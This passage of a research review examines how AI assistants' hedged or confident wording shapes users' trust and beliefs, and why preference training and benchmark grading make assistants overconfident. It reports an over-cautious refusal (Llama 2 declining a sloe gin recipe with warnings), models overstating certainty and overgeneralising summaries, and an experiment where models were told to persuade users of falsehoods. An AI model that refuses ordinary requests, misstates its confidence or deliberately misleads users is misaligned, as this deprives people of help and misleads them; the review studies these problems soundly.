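Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, and least confident in bare statements. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it did not. The Bayes factor for short explanations against bare statements was over 100.

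Long explanations did not help readers spot mistakes. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the Bayes factor favoured no difference. Both figures are low partly because the experiment used both sure and unsure wording for right and wrong answers, so the wording did not indicate which answers were right.

Length was also unrelated to accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers used all the versions about equally often for each question, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate. Someone able to assess the reasons in a long explanation could still have found them useful, but most participants knew little about the subjects, and the model had explained its wrong answers as readily as its right ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers processed the explanations shallowly and treated length as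 a sign of accuracy.

### Matching words to model confidence

Wording strongly affected readers' confidence in an answer. For all three models, readers were least confident when the answer began with "I am not sure", more confident when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began with "I am sure". If an assistant chose among these phrases according to its internal probabilities, readers should therefore judge its answers more accurately.

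Steyvers and colleagues tested this by keeping only the ratings in which a participant had happened to see wording that matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" up to a probability of 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75 and "sure" above that. Compared with default wording, matched wording closed about 70% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and half of it for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, readers' calibration error fell below the model's. The discrimination gap shrank by about 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 50% for GPT-4o mini.

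These estimates are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, readers had a calibration error of 0.20 and a discrimination of 0.65. That is still better than with default wording, but the improvement is only a little over half as large as with the best thresholds. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and matching again reduced both gaps. No participant used an assistant that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, so the experiments could not show whether readers would learn to trust the hedges more over time.

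Matched wording helped participants judge the assistant's answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Their accuracy did not improve because knowing that an answer is doubtful isn't enough to find a better one. Outside the experiment, they could have looked up the answers that the assistant hedged.

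### Newer models

The models in that study are now several generations old, so the size of the gaps is mainly of historical interest. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested newer models with a different method. They had people rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, and trained a small program to predict the ratings, which it typically did to within about 7 points. They then used the program to score how confident models' answers to factual questions sounded, with a plain prompt and with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. The table shows results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions.

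| Model | Calibration error: plain | Calibration error: told to hedge | Discrimination: plain | Discrimination: told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

With a plain prompt, the wording of answers from GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick gave readers essentially no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding a simple instruction to the prompt made a large difference for Claude Sonnet 4 but hardly any for GPT-5. The problem therefore also occurred in newer models than those Steyvers and colleagues tested, although its size depended on the model and the prompt.

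The calibration errors look much worse than the earlier ones partly because SimpleQA is hard. GPT-5 mini answers only about 20% of its questions correctly, so its confidently worded answers are usually wrong. On an easier set, where it gets nearly 60% right, its plain wording had a calibration error of 0.25 and a discrimination of 0.54, close to the results for GPT-3.5's readers.

Tao and colleagues measured how sure the wording sounds, but a real reader might also be swayed by an answer's length or by what they already know. The team discarded about three quarters of the human ratings, including any far from the average. The program therefore represents a typical reader and leaves out the kind of disagreement found in the avalanche study.

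More recent work also finds that information is lost between a model's internal probabilities and its words. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), internal probabilities were the best calibrated measure of confidence on multiple-choice questions, followed by the agreement between repeated answers, then hedges. Confidence that the models stated as a number was the worst calibrated.

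### Hedges in other languages

Speakers of different languages hedge to different degrees, so a translated phrase may not have the same effect in every language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how models use such phrases in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and how people respond to them in all but Mandarin.

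Researchers gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of several languages, with example answers that included sure and unsure phrases. Native or advanced speakers rated how certain the models' phrases sounded. GPT-4o's phrasing broadly matched how speakers of each language tend to express certainty. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak, such as "I think", whereas strong phrases made up 80% in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English.

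To measure reliance, the researchers recruited three groups of 45 people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, along with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Because the rest was hidden, they could judge the AI's answer only by its opening words.

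| Measure | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong phrases | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's answers with strong phrases were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Both, multiplied | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row shows the estimated rate at which a person would accept a wrong answer when GPT-4o uses a strong phrase. This overreliance is about 1.6 times as common in Japanese as in English. Part of the difference comes from accuracy, since GPT-4o answered 81% of the English questions correctly and 76% to 78% of those in the other languages.

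The ranking changes after accounting for how often the model uses strong phrases. In German, 53% of GPT-4o's phrases were strong, so overreliance on them would affect about 5.1% of all answers. In Japanese, no more than 41% were strong, so it would affect at most 4.8%. But these figures exclude wrong answers that people accept despite a hedge, and the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues conclude that the larger number of hedges in Japanese does not protect readers, because readers discount them.

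People relied on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on answers with phrases that express strong confidence. An assistant therefore doesn't need words like "certainly" to sound sure, because readers treat the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. Models usually give plain answers unless someone asks them to state their certainty.

Terranova and colleagues studied seven languages, adding Italian and Hindi. They asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that the AI seemed to have in each of 80 answers per language. The average range was 39–61% in English, 34–60% in Japanese and 47–69% in Italian. Compared with English speakers, Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least certain phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones.

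The Japanese result and the high reliance that Rathi and colleagues found can both be true, because judging how sure an AI sounds is different from deciding whether to rely on it. Someone may find an answer tentative and still accept it. The two studies also used different phrases and people. Terranova and colleagues had only seven to ten raters per language, so one or two unusual raters could shift an average noticeably.

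## What stated confidence does to the user's own belief

A reader may notice that an assistant sounds sure, and even think it is probably right, but still keep a contrary view. Wu and colleagues tested how tone affects the belief itself in 304 American adults, using their measures of belief shift and belief switch.

Each participant judged 12 factual claims, based on questions people had typed into a search engine, and 12 opinions from a Reddit debating forum. They rated each one, read a prepared AI answer and rated it again. Each answer had six versions, which combined low or high detail with a hedged (low-confidence), plain (medium) or emphatic (high) tone. The emphatic versions used phrases such as "undoubtedly", and the plain tone was the model's default.

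### Plain wording moved beliefs most

| Expressed confidence | Average belief shift | Trials in which the belief moved away from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.6 | 22.7% |
| Medium | 15.6 | 17.6% |
| High | 13.2 | 17.5% |

People moved furthest towards the assistant's position when it answered plainly, without hedging or stressing its certainty. In a regression that accounts for the type of task, the strength of the initial belief and other differences, plain answers shifted beliefs 5.8 points more than hedged ones (95% interval 3.6 to 8.1), and emphatic answers shifted them 3.4 points more than hedged ones (1.1 to 5.7). These estimates are for answers with little detail, but the effect of confidence did not differ significantly between low and high detail.

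The 2.4-point gap between plain and emphatic answers is only about twice its likely standard error, so the experiment is good evidence that hedging weakens an answer but only moderate evidence that emphasis does.

Plain wording also roughly doubled the odds that a participant changed sides (odds ratio 2.1, 1.5 to 3.0), while emphatic wording made no significant difference compared with hedging. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence makes people less willing to reverse their view. That may be right, but finding a significant effect for only one tone does not show that the two tones differ. Emphatic wording could also move views further without making people more likely to change sides, because a view can become stronger or weaker while staying on the same side.

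More detail raised the shift by 3.7 points (1.4 to 6.0) and more than doubled the odds of a switch. These effects were similar in size to those of tone. Tone had the largest effect on participants who had been unsure of their initial view.

Hedging also made more people move away from the assistant's position. Some of them did so because they misunderstood the answer. Participants misidentified the assistant's position in about 10% of trials, and 75% of those trials ended with a move away from it, compared with 13% of the rest. But misunderstanding was about as common with plain and emphatic answers as with hedged ones, so it can't explain why hedged answers led to the most moves away.

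In the fact-checking task, the assistant was always right, so every hedge on a factual claim was misplaced. Participants did not know the assistant was always right, and their accuracy rose from 63% to 80%. The experiment suggests that a misplaced hedge can keep people from a correct answer, but it can't show how much harm a confident wrong answer does. Participants may also have been unusually receptive, since 94% reported at least moderate trust in AI.

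### Hedges on right and wrong answers

A hedge is useful if it reduces people's acceptance of wrong answers more than their acceptance of right ones. Many experiments measure only the overall change in acceptance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the percentages it lists are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The large differences show that a few words can decide whether people rely on an answer, but they don't show whether people became better at choosing which answers to rely on.

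Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. One group saw answers without hedges. A second saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", on half of the answers, and a third saw impersonal ones, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers hedged right and wrong answers alike, so a hedge carried no information about accuracy.

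First-person hedges lowered participants' confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often. Their own answers also became more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, this improvement appeared to come from participants relying less on the system's wrong answers, although some overreliance remained. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

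The gain in accuracy also limits how much the hedges can have reduced agreement with right answers. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, and rejecting a right answer means giving the wrong one. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers,

participant accuracy = ½ × agreement with right answers + ½ × (1 − agreement with wrong answers)

Because accuracy rose, hedging must have lowered agreement with wrong answers more than agreement with correct ones. If both had fallen by 10 points, accuracy would have stayed the same.

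Hedges placed without regard to accuracy probably helped because participants were free to use other sources, so a hedge could prompt them to look up the answer. Checking usually confirms a right answer and exposes a wrong one. Wu and colleagues, however, told their participants not to consult anything else, so a hedge could do little except make them trust the answer less.

Xu, Song and Lee (2025) compared three levels of stated uncertainty in *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, where 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with a model's help. Medium uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than low or high uncertainty, whether or not the model was accurate. This resembles the result for medium confidence in the belief-shift experiment, but the two labels may not match, because medium uncertainty may still involve a mild hedge. Average trust and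 performance also don't distinguish reliance on good suggestions from reliance on bad ones.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) offers the clearest comparison of right and wrong advice. In the study, 210 people in the UK read recorded conversations in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. The person could not see the AI's board, and the AI had picked the right piece in only 36% of the excerpts. Participants took the person's role and said whether they would accept each move or intervene, for example by asking the AI to check. Each group saw a different version of the AI's messages.

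| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

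With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. When the messages described the piece, people could compare it with the instruction and caught more errors, even though the AI sounded just as confident. Adding hedges only to wrong moves helped further, though people also accepted slightly fewer right moves. With these hedges, they decided about as well as participants who could see the board.

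The researchers placed these hedges using their knowledge of the right piece, which no real assistant would have. In the more realistic version, the assistant hedged whenever the model's estimates of which piece the person meant were widely spread. Of the 42 moves it hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so a hedge should have lowered a reader's belief that a move was right only from 36% to 31%. Participants reacted far more strongly, and their acceptance of right moves dropped from 87% to 49% when the assistant hedged them.

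About 64 of every 100 moves were wrong. Per 100 moves, perfectly placed hedges would lead people to accept about 13 fewer wrong moves and about 2 fewer right ones than descriptions alone. The model's own hedges would lead them to accept about 4 fewer wrong moves and about 7 fewer right ones. The differences between the model's hedges and no hedges were not statistically significant, so these hedges may not be harmful, but there is no sign that they helped. Participants also only said what they would do, and a live partner could have asked a question and learned from the reply.

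### How an assistant's certainty spreads to the user

Stated confidence can also change how sure users are of their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict other people's incomes in three stages of 40 cases each. Participants worked alone in the first stage, with an AI that gave its confidence as a number in the second, and alone again in the third. Their confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's level during the second stage and remained closer to it in the third.

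Earlier experiments found the same convergence between people who see or hear how confident their partners are. Researchers usually explain it as imitation, some of it unconscious. It may also be sensible while the AI is present, because if the AI gives 95% on one case and 55% on another, the user has a clue about which case is easier. It is harder to justify why the convergence persisted in the third stage, when the AI gave no clues about the cases.

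Users can lose calibration when their confidence changes but their skill doesn't. Suppose a user gets 65% of cases right and reports 65% confidence. If working with an AI that usually states 85% confidence raises the user's confidence to 75% without improving their accuracy, the user is now overconfident by 10 points. An AI that expresses low confidence could also make a capable user underconfident.

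The convergence also undermines a common way of dividing work between people and AI, which is to follow whichever is more confident about a case. This works only if comparing their confidence shows which is more likely to be right, and the comparison shows this less reliably once the user's confidence follows the AI's.

Participants who learned after each decision whether it was correct aligned less with the AI, so users who lack such feedback are more exposed to its influence. But no group completed all three stages without the AI, so practice could explain part of the change. The AI also stated its confidence as a number, and a word like "undoubtedly" might have a weaker or stronger effect.

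Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, calls the effect confidence transfer and describes it as robust, which seems premature. The other experiment Koch cites in support concerns a different effect, in which people relied too much on advice because they knew it came from an AI. Koch also describes work by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people who solved law-school admission problems with a model's help overestimated their scores by about four points. These people may have picked up the model's certainty, or they may have mistaken the quality of its work for their own understanding.

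### Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

*Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people can learn from experience how much to rely on an assistant's stated confidence. It describes this learning with two quantities. Baseline trust is how much a person believes the AI in general, and confidence sensitivity is how much that belief rises with the AI's stated confidence. People adjust both after each trial, and learn more from some errors than from others.

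The distinction matters because assistants can mislead users in different ways. If an assistant's stated confidence is 10 points too high on every answer, users only need to lower their baseline trust. If it sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers, they should ignore its confidence.

People often report no change in their trust in an AI even after they find out whether it was right. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied 240 people who each made 30 decisions with AI advice about grammar, travel plans and images. After each decision, they learned whether the AI had been correct and estimated its future accuracy. The estimate stayed exactly the same 67.3% of the time. On average, estimates moved about half as far as a Bayesian benchmark implied.

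Some of this inertia is harmless. The benchmark treats a user's initial estimate as if it were based on a certain number of earlier observations. If the estimate is 80% and counts as 10 observations, one success should raise it to 9/11, or 82%, and one failure should lower it to 8/11, or 73%. A user who rounds to the nearest 5% would still report 80% after the success. Biswas and colleagues also warn that an unchanged answer may hide a small change of mind. They found that people were more likely to revise their estimate when the outcome surprised them.

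Outside the laboratory, users often don't learn the outcome. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, one at a time. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often it won that last argument.

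| Experiment and final question | Feedback on right answers | Assistant had always been right | Right half of the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant was confidently right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant was confidently right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
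| 4: participant was confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

With feedback, people trusted an assistant less if it had often been wrong. Without feedback, its record made no significant difference. Experiment 3 is the strongest test because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Its final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. An assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, and was wrong again, still persuaded 48% of the people who had received no feedback. Only about 3% of people that confident would have switched by chance. The 48% is not significantly higher than the 38% for the assistant with a perfect record, so it does not mean that errors made an assistant more persuasive.

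The researchers had instructed the models, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make false claims. The 48% therefore measures how well a model can mislead people when told to, not the effect of ordinary mistakes. Confident assertion alone persuaded far fewer people. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a message that gave the "correct" answer without any argument. Without feedback, it persuaded 19% of them if earlier messages had been right and 16% if they had been wrong, at most half the share that a conversation persuaded.

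Participants noticed some of the errors. In the earlier conversations of Experiment 3 without feedback, assistants won 81% of disagreements when they argued for the truth and 48% when they argued for a falsehood. Participants in Experiment 2 also rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one. Yet neither group relied on it significantly less in the final conversation. People who resist a bad argument may still not know who was right until an outside source gives them the answer.

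Feedback did not fully correct trust either. In Experiment 1, participants still sided with the assistant in 61% of final arguments after feedback had exposed four errors in a row. They had some justification, because four failures would lower an estimate of 80% only to 8/14, or 57%, under the Bayesian benchmark above, and these participants had little idea of the answer themselves.

Experiment 4 also included human advisers. In the first conversation, before any adviser had a track record, assistants won 83% of disagreements and human advisers won 50%. After that, a perfect track record did not significantly raise the assistants' success rate in the planned comparison, but a mixed record lowered it. Users seem to start with high trust in assistants and lose it when they see errors, so an assistant can keep trust it hasn't earned if its errors stay hidden.

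In earlier experiments with human advisers, people could judge an adviser's quality without feedback, partly by noting how often the adviser confidently agreed with them. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by making the assistant agree with each participant exactly half the time, on questions that participants had answered correctly half the time. In ordinary use, people who know a subject well could learn something about an assistant's quality from how often it agrees with them, but agreement is a poor guide when the assistant tends to agree with whatever its users say.

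### When more confidence persuades and when it backfires

Removing a hedge makes an assistant's answer more persuasive in most of these experiments, but adding "undoubtedly" to a plain answer does not seem to help and may hurt. This fits Rathi and colleagues' finding that readers already treat a plain answer as confident, which leaves little for emphasis to add.

Emphasis could reduce persuasion because it looks like an attempt to persuade, which can make readers suspicious, or because it suggests that somebody doubts the claim. These experiments don't directly support either explanation. Both would help reconcile the results with the confidence heuristic, because the overconfident financial adviser that students preferred made stronger claims about the stocks and did not just use a stronger tone.

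Confidence backfires more clearly when people discover an error, as it did for the witnesses who were confident but wrong. If the error goes unnoticed, a confident tone keeps its advantage over a hedged one. Jones and colleagues did not vary tone, and Wu and colleagues gave no feedback, so it remains untested whether a confident assistant loses trust faster than a hedging one as users discover its errors.

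The user's own knowledge offers some protection. Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments and estimate that assistants persuaded people who were 90% confident about 17 percentage points more often when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point. Tone also had its largest effect on people with weak initial views. A confident wrong answer is therefore most likely to sway the users who know least about the question, who are also the most likely to ask it.

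## Why assistants sound surer than they are

Readers take an unhedged answer as a confident one, and assistants leave out hedges by default, even when they are likely to be wrong. This is partly because of how developers make assistants. A model already has some information about its own accuracy before it is turned into an assistant, but much of that information is missing from the wording of its answers.

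### What a model learns in pretraining

In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose one continuation follows a certain passage 70% of the time and another follows it the other 30%. A model that gives the first continuation 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 95% averages 0.93. Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest when the probability matches the real frequency, so pretraining rewards calibration, at least about text.

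Some of this calibration carries over to answering questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured how confident models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were in the meaning of an answer, whatever its wording. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly, even at the smallest size. When they wrote out their reasoning first, they were poorly calibrated on mathematics problems and tended to be underconfident.

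Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then usually on people's preferences between answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect of this training on six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table gives the average calibration error across the six models.

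| How the researchers measured confidence | Base model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when shown an answer | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase chosen by the model, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The assistants were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the base models, but their calibration was worse on every measure. Gemma 3 4B changed the most, with its error on the first measure rising from 0.06 to 0.42. It was right 58% of the time, so it would have had about the same error if it had given every answer it chose a probability near 100%.

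The errors in the last three rows are larger partly because the researchers asked about each of the four options, three of which were wrong. A model that was certain of every option would have an error of 0.75. The assistants' error of 0.61 for stated percentages therefore means they expressed high confidence in many wrong answers.

The assistants were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true" and 27 points when it was measured by confidence phrases, but for the largest Llama model, the difference in stated confidence was under 3 points.

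### Information that does not reach the wording

An assistant's wording can fail to reflect everything it could tell about its own accuracy. Tao and colleagues found that, on the difficult questions of SimpleQA, wording separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than other measures did. One such measure is to ask a model the same question several times and check how often the answers agree in meaning. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this gave a discrimination of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance, while the model's plain wording gave 0.47. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 0.75 and 0.51.

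Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage sometimes reveals uncertainty that its wording does not, but the best method depends on the model. GPT-5's plain wording did not separate right answers from wrong ones, while its stated percentages did, with a discrimination of 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4's stated percentages did no better than chance (0.49), but its wording separated them well once the prompt told it to hedge when unsure.

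Asking a model to express its certainty in words doesn't always help readers judge its accuracy. When Rathi and colleagues tried this, 39% of the strongly worded answers from the larger of two Llama 3.1 models were wrong, as were 49% of those from the smaller. Each Llama model was about equally accurate whether its wording was weak, moderate or strong.

### What raters reward

In preference training, raters compare answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

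P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn higher scores. The scores do not record why raters preferred an answer, so if raters tend to favour assertive, long or neatly formatted answers, the assistant can learn to write that way whether or not doing so makes its answers more accurate.

The best-known evidence on assertiveness comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Paid raters, who were told to check facts online, marked factual errors in the answers. The researchers also checked a smaller sample themselves.

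| Tone of the answers | Raters found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, but raters found the fewest in them. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone and knew what they were testing, so their percentages are rough. But they found errors in assertive answers eleven times as often as raters did, and the small sample can't explain a gap that large. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

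Other raters scored the answers' overall quality, and their scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This does not show that assertiveness raised the scores, because a good answer may also come across as more assertive. Raters gave higher scores to longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did, so training a model on such scores would penalize wrong answers less than refusals.

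*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four public sets of preference data and found that raters disliked hedges but did not favour emphasis. They chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones, and chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones. Similarly, plain answers moved beliefs most in Wu and colleagues' experiment. A dislike of hedges is therefore enough to make an assistant sound confident.

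Raters may also have had good reason to reject the hedged answers. In the same paper's tests of nine models from 2023, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. The preference data did not hold content fixed, so some of the raters' apparent dislike of hedging could be a dislike of worse answers.

### Reward models and stated confidence

A reward model can exaggerate what raters prefer. *Relying on the Unreliable* took a reward model trained on the same four data sets and had it score only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula above, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, but their actual preference was mild. Openings without answers are unusual text, though, so the model's scores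 for them may not carry over to complete answers.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score, on a scale from 0 to 10, to two copies of the same answer. One copy got a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether raters had preferred or rejected the answer. Because the copies were otherwise identical, their quality can't explain the preference.

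Results are mixed on whether training with such reward models makes assistants more overconfident. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary preference training worsened calibration, but their figures for Llama3-8B show a lower calibration error after training in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral-7B, the error rose slightly in 5 of the 6 tests without written reasoning.

A model's calibration error can fall while the model stays overconfident. On a set of school mathematics problems, preference training raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 74% when it wrote out its reasoning, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Both errors almost equal the share of wrong answers, so the model stated nearly full confidence in all its answers both before and after training. Its calibration error fell only because more of its answers were right.

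In this case, the overconfidence was already there after training on example answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* found a different pattern in the GPT-3 family, where the base model and the version trained on examples used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the version with preference training did the opposite. Newer measurements by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues show that the finished assistants were much less well calibrated than the base models, but they combine the effects of both kinds of training, so they don't show which does more harm.

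### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers also choose between versions of a model by their scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Kalai and co-authors pointed out in 2025 that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer (cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

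Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. One guesses on the remaining 40, with a 25% chance of being right each time, so on average it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The other answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60 with no wrong answers. A benchmark that counts only correct answers ranks the guesser higher, although many users would be better off with the other model. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking, with an average of 40 points for the guesser and 60 for the other model.

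This kind of grading explains why a model answers when it doesn't know, but it explains less well why the answer sounds sure. A grader that looks only at the answer gives "It might be Canberra" the same point as "It's Canberra", so the grading neither discourages hedges nor counteracts raters who dislike them. Developers can change both the grading and the rewards, and several training methods attempt this.

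### How certainty grows in summaries

An assistant can also sound too sure about someone else's work. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that went further than the study did. For example, a summary might turn "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". The second sentence claims more, even without a word like "certainly", because it no longer limits the finding to the trial.

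DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of their summaries, and most models did so even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, for instance, about 55% of the models' summaries would.

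### Text that passes from model to model

More and more text passes through several models before a person reads it. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on the important parts of a text 100 times in a row, with each copy seeing only the previous version. One text, a 195-word news article about library renovations, shrank to about 50 words. Hedges were among the first details to disappear, and half were gone after one step. But claims disappeared just as fast, so losing a hedge did not always leave an unhedged claim.

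Ghafouri and Ferrara next measured certainty directly, using ten short texts they had written about artificial sweeteners and weight. The texts gave the same facts, but their assertiveness ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale. After 100 steps, all ten were close to 4.4. The four most hedged texts became more assertive by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the five most assertive became less so by 1.3 to 2.6 points. The model therefore moved every text towards a moderate tone, weakening both strong doubt and strong certainty.

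About 200 people then read either the original versions or the final ones and rated them from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Hedged text: original | Hedged text: after 100 steps | Assertive text: original | Assertive text: after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Appropriately confident | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
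| Would share the text | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

Readers found the final version of the hedged text more credible and convincing, and they were more willing to share it, but they were no more willing to use sweeteners. The rewriting could therefore help a claim spread even if it doesn't change readers' own behavior.

Added certainty can't fully explain the gain in credibility, because the assertive text became less assertive and gained just as much as the tentative one. Readers may have preferred the moderate tone, or something else about the model's prose. The original texts were also unusually confident or unusually tentative, with phrases such as "mathematical fact" and "speculative", so a text that began with ordinary confidence might gain less.

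### When assistants hedge too much

Assistants don't always err towards certainty. GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, and GPT-4o used mostly weak phrases in Japanese. Three of the nine models in *Relying on the Unreliable* did not use emphatic phrases significantly more often than hedges. Models can also sound less forceful than human authors, and readers of the COVID-19 fact-checks mentioned the models' neutral tone.

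Preference training can make assistants more cautious, because raters and developers also want them to avoid harm. Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B, a model with extensive preference training, how to make sloe gin. It gave no recipe and warned that making sloe gin might be illegal in some places and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients. A model without preference training gave a recipe, although it described sloes as "prune plums". Llama 2's warnings were about the risks of the task, not the chance that its information was wrong. An assistant can therefore attach warnings to many of its answers without showing readers which ones contain mistakes.

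## How much of an assistant's influence is style and how much is content

A hedge can reduce the influence of an assistant's answer, but this does not show how much of that influence came from style. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they interpret the same experiments differently.

### Two accounts of why assistants persuade

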